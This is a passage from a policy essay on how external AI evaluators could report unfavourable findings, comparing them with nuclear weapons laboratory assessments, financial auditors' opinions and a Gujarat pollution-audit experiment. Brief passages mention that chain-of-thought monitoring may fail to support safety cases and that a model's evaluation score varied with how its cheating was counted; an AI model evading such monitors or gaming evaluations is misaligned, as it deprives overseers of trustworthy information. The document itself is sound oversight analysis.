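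These findings weaken any safety argument that depends on reading a model's chain of thought, and several developers have made such arguments. But the main conclusions are about frontier models in general, not any named developer's safety case. Readers would have to work out which safety cases are affected without seeing the private documents that would show how heavily each company relies on such monitoring.

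### What a government evaluator can do

Government evaluators can report a finding directly to people with the power to act on it. If a minister learns that a new model can attack hospital networks, the government can warn hospitals before the release without having to persuade the developer or publish anything. Private evaluators can brief officials too, but their confidentiality agreements may limit what they can say.

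Government evaluators can also use expertise that private evaluators can't easily hire. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes the institute's close work with the National Cyber Security Centre and defence science agencies. Someone who knows from classified sources how foreign hackers operate can judge better than an outsider whether a model would help them. The US agreements also allow testing in classified settings.

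Neither institute can force a developer to hand over a model. The European Commission's AI Office has stronger powers under the EU's AI Act, which it has been able to enforce against developers of general-purpose models since August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself if the information isn't enough, and seek fines for refusal. A developer can't respond to a critical evaluation by ending the relationship. But the act also requires officials to protect trade secrets, so the AI Office may obtain evidence that it can't publish.

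None of the UK or US publications described here told the public that an American developer's safety conclusion was wrong. UK AISI comes closest, because it publishes named results and its inability to check GPT-5.5's final safeguards became public. CAISI, now renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has less room to disagree publicly. According to NIST's page, it leads unclassified evaluations, so the most alarming results about cyber abilities may end up in the classified process, where the NSA's director controls who sees them. An official who disputed a developer's claim based on those results could tell cleared colleagues, but could commit a crime by telling anyone else.

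## Dissent inside the nuclear weapons laboratories

American nuclear weapons scientists have worked under the same threat of prosecution for decades, and their government has set up ways for them to disagree in secret. Two of its three weapons laboratories, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, are old rivals that each design nuclear explosives. The third, Sandia, designs the other parts of the weapons. The country last tested a nuclear weapon in September 1992, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002). Without test explosions to settle disputes about warheads, the government relies on calculations, tests of components and expert judgement, so it needs to know when the experts disagree.

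### The annual assessment

President Clinton ordered yearly reports on the condition of the weapons in August 1995, when he announced that the United States would negotiate a ban on nuclear tests. Congress later wrote the requirement into law. Shalles (2020), in *The Annual Assessment Reporting Process*, describes a cycle at Los Alamos that starts in January and ends in March of the following year:

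1. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that oversees the laboratories, tells the director what each assessment must cover.
2. Los Alamos and Sandia write a report on each of their weapons, and revise it through three drafts between March and July. Livermore, the NNSA and military officers comment on the second draft. The reports summarize existing evidence, such as inspections, flight tests and investigations of defects.
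3. Four teams from Livermore separately assess the four Los Alamos weapons. They give preliminary findings to Los Alamos staff in April and brief the director in August.
4. A red team, which is a group whose job is to challenge the assessments, reads the drafts and interviews staff. It includes experts from all three laboratories and gives the director a written report in August.
5. The director signs a letter by the end of September. It goes to the secretaries of energy and defense and to the Nuclear Weapons Council, a joint body of their two departments. The head of US Strategic Command sends a separate letter, informed by a panel of retired weapons experts.
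6. The secretaries send the letters to the President by 1 February, with their own comments.
7. The President forwards everything to Congress by 15 March.

Livermore's weapons go through a similar process, in which Los Alamos supplies the rival teams.

The legal basis was 50 U.S.C. 2525 until December 2025, when Congress repealed it and put similar provisions in 10 U.S.C. 6117. The current text, *Annual Assessments and Reports to the President and Congress*, requires reports from "the head of each national security laboratory" and the commander of Strategic Command. The secretaries must give the President "each report, without change". They can attach a rebuttal, but they can't lawfully edit a letter or hold it back. If the President doesn't forward the letters on time, the laboratory directors and the commander must brief the congressional defense committees by 30 March.

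Every laboratory director must say whether any problem requires a nuclear test to resolve, and must identify anything that impairs their ability to judge the weapons accurately. AI evaluators, by contrast, have to negotiate for the right to describe such limits. A companion provision, the U.S. Code's *Advice to President and Congress Regarding Safety, Security, and Reliability*, forbids anyone to punish or constrain a director for giving the President or Congress professional views on the weapons.

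Scientists below the director have much less protection. The red team reports to the director, whose letter has to include only "a concise summary" of its findings and a discussion of them. The Livermore teams finish their written reports in December, more than two months after the Los Alamos director has signed. The President therefore learns of criticisms of Los Alamos in its director's words. Colleagues at the other laboratories might object to an unfair summary, but this law gives the red team no route of its own to Congress. The rival teams are also optional, since the NNSA "may" establish them but does not have to.

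All of these reports reach the President and Congress only in classified form. In Los Alamos National Laboratory's own account, *foundation of stockpile confidence*, an employee says the laboratory can give national leaders confidence in the weapons every year. The public can't see how much disagreement lies behind that confidence.

### How well the reviews work

Congress asked for an outside study of these reviews, and the National Academies published it as *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015). The study committee judged peer review at the laboratories mostly "healthy and robust". Each laboratory took part in about 800 reviews a year, roughly half of which included experts from elsewhere.

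Los Alamos and Livermore use different computer codes and different models of how plutonium behaves. Both have more reason to trust an answer when their calculations agree, and when the calculations differ, the teams try to find out why and usually learn something about the physics. The committee noted a worry that the laboratories were becoming too similar, because staff moved between them and officials encouraged the laboratories to share codes.

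As a hypothetical example, suppose each laboratory would miss a certain flaw 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss it only 4% of the time. But if they use the same codes and assumptions and always make the same mistakes, both will miss it 20% of the time, and the second review adds nothing.

Outside reviewers sometimes found errors that internal reviews had missed. In one case, a reviewer from Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment who hadn't worked on weapons systems found a mathematical error that Sandia's own reviews had not caught. The error affected a safety signal in a system for arming and firing a weapon, and the Air Force made changes to reduce the problem.

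However, correct criticism didn't always lead to a repair. The Air Force and Navy sometimes declined to follow reviewers' recommendations, perhaps because of cost. Reviewers once found a deteriorating component but didn't make a strong enough case to persuade the production team to pay for a full solution. The National Academies also found that, outside the major reviews, Los Alamos and Livermore had no written guidance on when to hold a review or how to respond to its findings.

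The study contains good evidence that secrecy can help people accept criticism. The rival teams' assessments go only to the director who asked for them, and no funding depends on the results. The committee thought this made constructive exchanges much more likely. By contrast, when the laboratories competed to design a replacement warhead, each had to criticize the other's design at a large meeting in front of defence officials. Both designs improved, but people at the laboratories still resented this years later. AI developers might also concede more in private, as Anthropic did during METR's 2025 review.

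At a hearing recorded in the House Armed Services Committee's *National Academies Study on Peer Review and Design Competition* (2016), Paul Peercy, co-chair of the study committee, said that its members were unanimous but that some of the study's reviewers hadn't fully supported its conclusions. A congressman asked to see the reviewers' comments and learned that the Academies keep them confidential. The disagreement Peercy then described was about designing new weapons, so it may not have affected the findings on peer review.

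### Ray Kidder's review for Congress

In 1987, the Reagan administration opposed a nuclear test ban, arguing in part that the United States needed tests to keep its weapons reliable. Six members of Congress wanted a second opinion, and on 30 March they wrote to Livermore's director, Roger Batzel, to request one from Ray Kidder, a physicist at the laboratory. Kidder had already written short analyses of some of the evidence. The members wanted him to review all of it, including several secret documents, and to write both classified and unclassified reports.

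Batzel agreed, and told them that Kidder could send his findings whenever he was ready. He added that Kidder lacked recent experience of designing weapons and had never been responsible for judging the reliability of stockpiled weapons. Batzel asked George Miller, who ran Livermore's weapons work, to write a separate analysis. It appeared as Miller, Brown and Alonso (1987), *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability, Weapon Remanufacture*, with both letters attached.

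Kidder's report came out in October 1987, the same month as Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Maintaining the US stockpile of nuclear weapons*. He concluded that the existing weapons deserved a high degree of confidence and that the laboratories could rebuild them reliably without nuclear tests. Supporters of testing often cited problems with 14 weapon designs since 1958. Kidder thought these problems had little if any relevance to the weapons of 1987.

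Miller and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from much the same history. A third of the designs deployed since 1958 had needed nuclear tests after deployment to resolve problems, and in three-quarters of those cases testing had also revealed the problem. Two fairly recent warheads had produced smaller explosions than experienced designers predicted, and nobody could explain why. Miller and colleagues accepted that experts could probably manage without tests for a short time, but thought their judgement might start to decline within three to five years.

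Much of the dispute was about what counts as adequate testing. In *Stockpile reliability and nuclear test bans*, an earlier exchange with a supporter of testing, Kidder had limited his argument to "thoroughly tested" weapons. Miller and colleagues replied that no such weapon exists, because it is not practical to test a design under every condition it might meet. Their position implied that the old failures were a fair warning about the current weapons, while Kidder's implied that the failures showed only that earlier designers had tested too little.

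The public could read both unclassified reports but not the secret documents on which they partly relied. Kidder's dissent also seems to have made more evidence public, because Miller and colleagues included many facts that they said had never appeared in an unclassified publication. Members of Congress, who had the power to restrict testing, could also get the classified evidence.

Congress restricted nuclear testing in 1992, but the Cold War had ended by then, so it is hard to say how much Kidder contributed. A decade later the National Academy of Sciences concluded that confidence in the weapons had depended far more on inspections, skilled staff and manufacturing than on nuclear tests (the Acronym Institute reproduces the passage). This supports Kidder's general view. Miller and colleagues could fairly reply that the government replaced testing with an expensive programme of supercomputers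 and experiments, which they had partly recommended.

Kidder was able to keep disagreeing. The Federation of American Scientists' *Reports by Ray Kidder* lists two more of his official reports from 1991, on how many tests the government would need to make its weapons safer.

### The W76 dispute

The W76 is a submarine-launched warhead that made up about 1,500 of the 5,000 active US warheads in 2005. A small atomic bomb heats the inside of its uranium case, and radiation from the case ignites hydrogen fuel. The case has to hold together for only microseconds, but its designers made it very thin to save weight.

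Richard Morse, a physicist who had returned to Los Alamos in 1996, thought a warhead he was helping to assess would probably fail. In his research on laser fusion, tiny variations in a case had produced turbulence that stopped the fuel from igniting. Broad (2005) recounts in *A Fierce Debate on Atom Bombs From Cold War* that Morse raised this during the assessment. Morse says he was soon "disinvited" from it, and he left for Sandia.

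The W76 was then going through an unusually thorough review, in which two separate teams, one from Los Alamos and one from its rival Livermore, examined its design and test history. Everet Beckner, the NNSA official in charge of the arsenal, later said that the joint review found it "looks like a pretty good weapon". The finding has some value as evidence because Livermore had no reason to protect a Los Alamos design. But Morse complained that a particular physical effect had gone unaddressed for decades, and both teams could have overlooked it.

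Morse tried again before a planned $2 billion overhaul of the warheads. At a secret meeting at Los Alamos in March 2004, he and three other critics presented their concerns to laboratory and federal officials, including Beckner. Morse called the meeting "a verbal mud-wrestling match" and thought the officials weren't candid. Beckner said the meeting and later analyses left him with high confidence in the weapon.

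The public learned of the argument that July from New Mexico newspapers. Lewis (2005), in *W-76, Nuclear Testing and the Reliable Replacement Warhead Program*, credits John Fleck of the *Albuquerque Journal*, whose reporting prompted published letters from Morse and from a defender of the warhead. Days after the first reports, the director of Los Alamos scheduled a secret symposium on the difficulty of understanding how such cases behave. He may have planned it anyway, but the timing suggests that publicity got the critics more attention than the March meeting had.

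Readers learned the general physics, the critics' conclusion and the officials' denial. The detailed calculations and test data stayed secret, and Beckner wouldn't discuss whether the government might thicken the case, so outsiders couldn't tell who was right. Beckner and his colleagues could act on the secret evidence, and Congress controlled the money. In November 2004, Congress funded a programme to design more reliable warheads, and Beckner said that the W76 was a candidate. According to the National Academies, Congress cancelled the programme before anyone had built a prototype, while the W76 went through an extensive overhaul.

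### The conditions for effective dissent, applied to AI

Kidder and Morse both reached people who could read the secret evidence and act on it. The government owns the weapons, so officials who accept a criticism can order a repair. AI evaluators can rarely report to anyone with both kinds of access and authority. Transluce's full findings go to a board committee rather than an outside authority, and US officials who read CAISI's results can't block a release. Some proposals would create an outside recipient with clearance to see everything.

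The duty to report makes bad news easier to deliver. A laboratory director has to answer the same questions every year, so answering them doesn't look like an attack on anyone. An AI evaluator usually has to decide whether voicing a disagreement is worth the trouble it may cause. METR stated in 2024 that it had no responsibility to disclose its early findings. A laboratory director is legally required to report, though this doesn't guarantee candour, since a director can still write a bland letter.

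AI evaluators fall furthest short of the weapons laboratories in access to data. By law, Livermore's teams can use all the inspection and test data on every weapon, and they run their own calculations. The U.S. Code also calls for each laboratory to have "full and complete access to all weapons data" for peer review. In its autumn assessment of Anthropic, by contrast, METR worked mainly from records that the company chose to share.

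This gap would be hard to close, because AI developers could lose customers if rivals studied their work, while Los Alamos loses none when Livermore studies its designs. The people best equipped to check Anthropic's research probably work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Anthropic redacted METR's evidence partly to keep it from such competitors. Government evaluators don't compete with developers, so they could do more of this work if developers gave them the data.

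The nuclear record is mixed on whether dissenters can keep their position. Kidder went on writing official reports, but Morse says he lost his place in the assessment. A senior scientist who spoke to Broad wanted anonymity, fearing retaliation for releasing confidential information. Congress had helped Kidder by asking for him by name, which most dissenters can't count on. The law against retaliation covers directors but not their staff.

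METR's researchers don't work for the developers they criticize, but a developer can stop inviting them. A Los Alamos director who disliked this year's red team would still have to appoint one next year and include experts from both other laboratories.

Shared interests can undermine even a well-designed system of internal dissent. Los Alamos and Livermore competed over designs but had the same interest in testing. Miller and colleagues used draft material from a Los Alamos scientist in their case against a test ban, and they recommended more tests and new research facilities. The rival laboratory's view on a test ban would have been much less useful than Kidder's.

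Critics suspected the same motive behind the replacement warheads. The Arms Control Association's *If it Ain't Broke* argued that the programme would keep "funds flowing for many years" to the laboratories. But the laboratories didn't always act in their financial interest. In late 2006, Los Alamos and Livermore judged that the plutonium cores of existing warheads would last more than 85 years. The Arms Control Association noted that this weakened a major argument for replacing them.

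AI evaluators and developers have less of this common interest, because a nonprofit such as METR doesn't make money when a model sells well. But people in the same circles may share assumptions and overlook the same problem, and a second evaluator from those circles might miss it too.

The public can check AI evaluators better than it can check the weapons laboratories. Once a developer releases a model, anyone can test some of the developer's claims about what it does, whereas nobody outside the government can examine a W76 warhead. Outsiders can't test models that a company uses only internally, so for those they depend on evaluators much as they depend on the laboratories. Even then, METR was able to tell the public in November that Anthropic had understated its acceleration. A weapons scientist who found the public version of a secret assessment misleading could tell Congress, but might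 go to prison for publishing a comparison of the two.

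## How client-paid financial auditors give unfavourable opinions

Financial auditors check a company's accounts on behalf of its shareholders, but the company pays them and can replace them. METR avoids that kind of dependence by refusing cash from AI developers. Despite depending on their clients, US auditors warn the public every year that some of those clients may not survive the next year. Like the directors of the weapons laboratories, auditors have a legal duty to report bad news, and they report it publicly.

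### The fixed forms of opinion

In the United States, auditors of listed companies must give their opinions in forms set by their regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Under the PCAOB's *AS 3101*, an auditor can give an unqualified or "clean" opinion only if the accounts as a whole are fair in all material respects. Otherwise it must use one of the three less favourable forms in *AS 3105* and state its reasons. A going-concern warning usually accompanies a clean opinion, because accounts can be accurate even when the company is running out of money.

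The examples in this table are about an imaginary furniture maker. The last column shows whether the SEC accepts annual accounts with that kind of opinion.

| Opinion | What it means | Example | Does the SEC accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unqualified | The accounts are fair | The company made a loss and reported it correctly | Yes |
| Qualified | The accounts are fair except for a stated problem | The company values a warehouse of unsold chairs at more than anyone would pay for them | No |
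| Adverse | The accounts as a whole are not fair | The company leaves out a subsidiary that owes most of its debt | No |
| Disclaimer for limited scope | The auditor saw too little to form an opinion | The company won't let the auditor see most of its sales records | No |
| Going-concern warning | The auditor has substantial doubt that the company will survive the coming year | The accounts are accurate, but a large loan falls due in June and the company can't repay it | Yes |

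If a company discloses serious doubts about its survival but has a convincing plan to deal with them, the auditor can take the milder step of adding a paragraph that draws readers' attention to the disclosure. According to the Center for Audit Quality's guide *Auditor Reporting COVID-19 Considerations* (2020), US auditors of listed companies have seldom used such paragraphs.

Auditors use fixed wording for unfavourable opinions, which makes them hard to miss. A company can dispute whether the doubt about its survival is substantial, but it can't get the auditor to call substantial doubt "some challenges". By contrast, readers of an AI evaluator's report often have to judge from the report's tone how worried the evaluator is.

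### Why US auditors almost never qualify an opinion

*Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees* (Lennox, 2002) covers 19,273 audit opinions from 1996 to 1998 on US companies not already in bankruptcy. Only 11 were qualified, 13 were disclaimers and none was adverse, but about 6% included a going-concern warning.

Most of this difference arises because the SEC does not accept the other unfavourable forms. A listed company that files accounts with a qualified opinion has not met its legal duty to file. It may lose its stock exchange listing, and it can't easily raise money from investors until it fixes the problem. Lenders may react too. Audit Analytics noted that when the drug company Valeant was late filing its accounts in 2016, anything except a clean opinion could have put it in default on substantial loans.

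When a furniture maker's auditor objects that the accounts overvalue its chairs, the finance director will usually lower the figure. The auditor then gives a clean opinion on the corrected accounts, and investors never learn about the disagreement. Anthropic similarly corrected parts of its sabotage report during METR's 2025 review, although METR was able to tell readers about the corrections.

US auditors publish adverse opinions every year on companies' internal controls, the procedures that should stop errors and fraud from reaching the accounts. The SEC accepts these opinions. Its Regulation S-X, which ReadRegs' *Title 17* reproduces, provides for either an unqualified or an adverse opinion on controls. Auditors' reluctance to give adverse opinions on the accounts themselves therefore seems to come more from the consequences of the opinion than from a general fear of criticising clients.

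The threat of a bad opinion only works if the auditor looks hard enough to find errors. According to the PCAOB's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules*, auditors had not gathered enough evidence for their opinions in about 40% of the 2022 audits its inspectors reviewed, up 11 percentage points from 2020. This doesn't mean that 40% of the accounts were wrong, and inspectors tend to choose riskier audits. But a clean opinion can mean that there were no errors, that the auditor corrected them, or that it didn't look properly.

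### Resignation letters and reports of illegal acts

An auditor that can't persuade a client can resign. In the United States, a listed company has four business days to disclose an auditor's resignation or dismissal under Item 4.01 of Form 8-K, the form companies use to announce important events. The company has to describe any significant disagreements with the auditor over the accounts in the last two years, including those they settled. It also has to disclose whether the auditor questioned the company's survival during that time, as Computerwoche's *SEC tries untangling some 8-K rules* explains.

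The company must then ask the auditor to state in a letter whether it agrees with this account, and must publish the letter. A company therefore can't quietly part with its auditor and give investors a false reason. A developer that used METR's silent exit would not have had to disclose anything.

Ernst & Young resigned as auditor of the server maker Super Micro Computer in October 2024. It wrote that it was "unwilling to be associated with the financial statements prepared by management", and the company's shares fell by about a third on the day the resignation became public. Super Micro disagreed with the decision. A committee it had set up found no evidence of fraud, and in February 2025 a new auditor gave the accounts a clean opinion. Investors could tell from the resignation that something had gone badly wrong between the company and its auditor, but not which accounts, if any, were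 false.

Most companies disclose much less when they change auditors. Lennox found that only 163 of 828 US companies that dismissed their auditors gave a reason, and the most common one was the need for lower fees.

In the UK, section 519 of the Companies Act 2006 requires the departing auditor of a listed company to write a statement of its reasons for leaving. Within 14 days, the company must either send the statement to its shareholders or ask a court to block it on the ground that the auditor is seeking needless publicity for something defamatory. Unless the court blocks it, the statement also goes on the public company register. But an auditor can satisfy the law with a bland reason, such as the end of its contract.

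US auditors have a further duty if they come across illegal conduct. Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act sets out the steps:

1. The auditor works out whether an illegal act has probably occurred. Unless the act is clearly trivial, it tells management and makes sure that the audit committee, the directors who oversee the audit, knows as well.
2. If the act materially affects the accounts and senior managers fail to deal with it, the auditor must report this to the full board when the failure would justify a resignation or a departure from the standard opinion.
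3. The board has one business day to inform the SEC and send the auditor a copy of its notice.
4. If the copy doesn't arrive in time, the auditor has one more business day to give the SEC its own report. It can resign as well, but it still has to send the report.

Private parties can't sue an auditor over what it writes in its report to the SEC. Auditors have rarely had to make such a report, but the rule strengthens their position in a dispute with a client, because they can truthfully tell the board that they will have to go to the SEC if the board does nothing.

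### What going-concern warnings predict

Going-concern warnings are the best evidence on whether client-paid auditors will give bad news, because auditors issue them often and researchers can see what happens afterwards.

Most companies that receive a going concern warning don't go bankrupt soon. *Are going concern issues disclosed in audit reports* examined 2,921 first-time warnings in the United States between 1999 and 2015, and found that 16.8% of the companies entered bankruptcy within a year. Similarly, among distressed UK companies audited between 1986 and 1993, three in four warnings weren't followed by failure before the next accounts came out.

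Auditors also fail to warn of many bankruptcies. Carson, Fargher and colleagues reviewed earlier research in *Auditor Reporting on Going-Concern Uncertainty* (2013) and reported that 40 to 50% of bankrupt US companies had received no warning in their last audit report.

A warning can still be informative even though both error rates look bad. Suppose auditors warn 60 out of 1,000 companies, and 10 of those 60 (about 17%) go bankrupt within a year. If auditors warn half of the companies that go bankrupt, then another 10 of the 940 companies without a warning (about 1%) also go bankrupt. A company with a warning is then roughly 16 times as likely to go bankrupt as one without. These are round numbers based on different samples, so the true ratio could be quite different.

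An auditor's warning that a company may fail is not necessarily a mistake if the company survives. *Auditing Going Concern Uncertainty* (Geiger, Gold and Wallage, 2021) points out that the standards require auditors to judge whether they have substantial doubt about a company's survival, and have never required them to predict its failure. An auditor could reasonably have substantial doubt about a company with a one in six chance of bankruptcy.

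An auditor can lose money whether or not it warns that a client may fail. Geiger and colleagues cite research showing that a client that survives after a warning is significantly more likely to change auditor before its next audit. But if a client fails without a warning, its auditor may face lawsuits and a damaged reputation, which are often costly.

In the earlier illustration of an evaluator's incentives, dissent carried an expected loss equal to one year's value of the relationship. Suppose an auditor faces the same expected loss from warning a client that has a 17% chance of failing, but must pay a penalty if the client fails without a warning. The auditor does better to warn once the penalty exceeds about six years' value of the relationship, because 0.17 × 6 is about 1. An AI evaluator can lose its access by speaking up, but it faces no comparable penalty for staying silent.

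The length of the auditor's contract also matters. Belgian companies must hire an audit firm for three years at a time. *Going-concern opinions, auditor switching, and the self-fulfilling prophecy effect* notes that this may make a client's threat to change auditor more credible in the third year, when the contract is about to end, than in the first two.

### Whether the warnings cause the failures

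Another reason for auditors to hesitate is that a warning may itself bankrupt the company, since banks might call in loans and suppliers might demand cash in advance. *Going concern modifications and the self-fulfilling prophecy* reports that US companies with a warning were more likely to declare bankruptcy than distressed companies without one, and interprets this as evidence that the warnings do harm.

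Another possible explanation for the difference is that auditors, who see order books, loan agreements and private forecasts that researchers don't, are good at picking out the distressed companies that are in the most trouble. *Do forecasts of bankruptcy cause bankruptcy?* (Papakostas, 2021) tries to separate these explanations by testing how the estimated effect changes under different assumptions about what the auditor knew privately. The analysis also assumes that a warning never makes bankruptcy less likely, although some warnings might, for example by forcing managers to cut costs or lenders to renegotiate.

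In the older UK data, by contrast, companies with a warning were no more likely to fail than those without, after researchers accounted for how distressed the companies were. The evidence is too mixed to say that warnings generally cause failures, although some very likely have. That possibility gives auditors a respectable argument for staying silent, since a partner who wants to keep a client can say, and perhaps believe, that a warning would put the client's workers out of a job.

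### Opinion shopping

A company that expects a bad opinion can look for an auditor who will give it a better one, which accountants call opinion shopping. US researchers had earlier concluded that this did not work, because new auditors' first opinions were on average no more favourable than the last opinions of the auditors they replaced.

Lennox (2000), in *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?*, argued that this was the wrong comparison and found evidence of opinion shopping in the UK. In 2002 he applied the same method to the United States. He used each company's finances and previous opinion to estimate its chance of receiving an unfavourable opinion, mostly a going-concern warning. He did this twice for each company, once supposing that it kept its auditor and once supposing that it hired a new one:

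**gain from switching = chance of an unfavourable opinion from the current auditor − chance from a new auditor**

Companies dismissed their auditors more often when switching would do more to reduce their chance of an unfavourable opinion, as we would expect if they shop for opinions. This relationship was very unlikely to be due to chance. Lennox estimated that opinion shopping motivated 142 of the 828 dismissals, or 17%, and that switching cut these companies' chance of an unfavourable opinion by 18 percentage points on average. For the other dismissals, new auditors were slightly harsher than the old ones would have been, which is why earlier researchers found little effect when they averaged all the dismissals together.

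Lennox couldn't observe companies' motives, so he counted a dismissal as opinion shopping if his model predicted that a new auditor would be more lenient. Some of those companies may only have wanted a cheaper audit, but two other findings support his interpretation. The dismissals he classed as opinion shopping came later in the year, when a company would have a better idea of what its auditor was going to write. They came an average of 49 days before the year-end, compared with 105 for the rest. Audit committees also approved only 38% of them, compared with 65% of the others. When a committee disapproved and the company went ahead anyway, the committee's independent members were more likely to leave.

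The 142 dismissals are less than 1% of the company-years in the sample, so this kind of opinion shopping was rare. The count excludes companies that got the opinion they wanted by threatening to dismiss their auditor, or that kept an auditor because it was lenient. The American Accounting Association's *Opinion-shopping for auditors pays off for troubled firms* (2019) points out that keeping an agreeable auditor can be opinion shopping too.

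Later reforms haven't ended opinion shopping. After Enron collapsed, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the PCAOB and tightened the rules on auditors' independence. Compliance Week's *SOX did not end audit opinion shopping, study says* describes research on more than 11,000 distressed US companies from 2004 to 2012, which suggests that they could still find auditors less likely to issue warnings. *Opinion-shopping* (Garcia Osma, Gill-de-Albornoz Noguer and colleagues, 2022) found that companies in Spain succeeded at it by changing audit firms but not by changing the partner in charge within the same firm.

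AI developers can shop for evaluators more easily than companies can shop for auditors, because developers don't have to announce a change of evaluator or hire one at all.

### KPMG and Carillion

KPMG audited Carillion, a large British construction and outsourcing company, for 19 years, earned £29 million in fees and never qualified its opinion. On 1 March 2017 it gave Carillion's 2016 accounts a clean opinion with no going-concern warning. In July, Carillion announced that it expected to lose £845 million on its contracts. It went into liquidation in January 2018 with liabilities of about £7 billion and only £29 million in cash.

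The Financial Reporting Council, which regulates UK auditors, fined KPMG £21 million in October 2023 for its work on Carillion. The regulator found that KPMG had not gathered enough evidence or properly challenged what Carillion's managers told it, including about whether the company could stay in business. KPMG also settled a £1.3 billion negligence claim from Carillion's liquidators for an undisclosed amount.

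KPMG had nearly everything that should help an auditor give bad news: standard wording for a warning, a duty to use it, full access to Carillion's books, and a real chance of being sued. None of this helped, because KPMG accepted the managers' optimistic view of the contracts and so had no disagreement to report. The penalties came years too late to help Carillion's staff and suppliers, though the size of the fine may have made other auditors more careful.

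### The Gujarat experiment

Almost no country has stopped clients from choosing and paying their financial auditors, so evidence from financial auditing can't easily show what would happen if one did. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested this change on environmental auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

Since 1996, Gujarat's High Court had required heavily polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who would visit three times a year, measure the pollution and report to the state regulator. Auditors could lose their licences for filing false reports, and they couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper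 one at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered all 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that had to have these audits. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system, which ran for two years and had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
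- A central pool, which the researchers had raised money for, paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers from independent colleges re-tested a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the plant.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the re-tests. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

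The researchers also arranged re-tests at plants that had stayed in the old system, to check the ordinary audits. For fine particles from boiler chimneys, auditors reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit, with 73% in a narrow band just below it. The re-tests found only 19% in that band and 59% over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors in the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal.

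The new system cut false reports of this kind by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution at the plants in the new one, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. Some false reporting continued under the new system. Auditors put 39% of plants just below the limit for chimney particles, compared with 14% in the re-tests.

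The plants responded by cutting their pollution, which six months after the last audit was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower than at plants under the old system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties from the regulator. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The size of the reduction depended partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, it shrank to 0.11, but they had good reason to think those readings were genuine.

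Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they can't say which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped in the new system when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay had an effect of its own. Central payment alone might have achieved very little. If the plants could still have chosen their auditors, the auditors would have had a reason to be lenient, and without re-tests a plant could have secretly paid its auditor.

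AI evaluations would be harder to check by re-testing than pollution readings. Two engineers with the same equipment should get similar readings from the same chimney. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol varied enormously depending on how METR counted cheating, so a different figure from a second evaluator wouldn't have shown that METR was dishonest. Re-tests could still catch simpler faults, such as an evaluator reporting tests it hadn't run.

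### What AI evaluators have in comparison

Financial auditors are paid by their clients but can still give unfavourable opinions because they have standard wording for them, a legal duty to give them, liability for keeping quiet and a regulator that reacts. AI evaluators mostly lack all four.

The closest thing external AI evaluators have to standard wording is the redaction statement, but each evaluator writes its own. Evaluators in the US have no legal duty to disagree publicly or to report their findings to an authority. They can be liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement, but no court or regulator has established that they are liable for missing a danger or failing to mention it.

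The regulator's reaction may be the most important of the four. Unfavourable opinions change companies' behaviour largely because the SEC won't accept accounts that receive them, and Gujarat's dirtiest plants cleaned up because the regulator could cut off their electricity. When METR wrote in May 2026 that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated research, Anthropic didn't have to correct anything to keep selling its models. The EU's AI Office could react more forcefully to a finding like that.

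AI evaluators have more freedom than auditors in how they write. METR could agree that Anthropic's overall risk was low while explaining in detail why the company's reasoning was weak, but an auditor's opinion on the accounts leaves very little room for that kind of disagreement. METR, at least, also depends less on clients' money. Evaluators seem less independent in their personal ties, however, because auditors must follow detailed SEC rules, whereas METR sets and enforces its own policy. The SEC's *Financial Reporting Manual* describes limits on auditors' financial, employment and business relationships with their clients, which should make them independent "both in fact and in appearance".

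### Redacted reports and disclaimers

An auditor disclaims an opinion for limited scope when it hasn't seen enough evidence to form one. METR's autumn 2026 assessment of Anthropic differs from such a disclaimer because METR saw the evidence and reached conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the important evidence from the version that readers saw.

In that respect METR's report is closer to an ordinary clean opinion. Investors never see the invoices and bank records behind an audit either, so they have to trust the auditor's judgement. They have more reason to trust it, however, because PCAOB inspectors can read the auditor's working papers, and so can a court if investors sue. As far as the public knows, nobody with that kind of authority has read the evidence Anthropic removed.

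An AI report comes closer to a disclaimer when the developer restricts what the evaluator can see. Apollo Research warned that this might happen when OpenAI narrowed its pilot. An auditor whose access was restricted in this way would disclaim an opinion and, under Regulation S-X, state why. The SEC would then reject the accounts, so a company that wants to stay listed has to give its auditor the access it needs. By contrast, OpenAI can release its models even if it keeps Apollo's access narrow.

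## What silence and endorsement tell an outside reader

The auditor of a listed company has to publish an opinion every year, so investors notice if one is missing. Nobody has to publish an outside evaluation of an AI model, so a reader who finds no report, or only a favourable one, has to work out what the evaluator would have done if it had found something bad.

### Four evaluators who stay silent

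Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, shows how much silence should change a reader's mind:

**chance of a problem after silence = *ps*₁ / (*ps*₁ + (1 − *p*)*s*₀)**

Here *p* is the chance, before any news, that the evaluator found a serious problem. The chance that it stays silent is *s*₁ if it found one and *s*₀ if it didn't.

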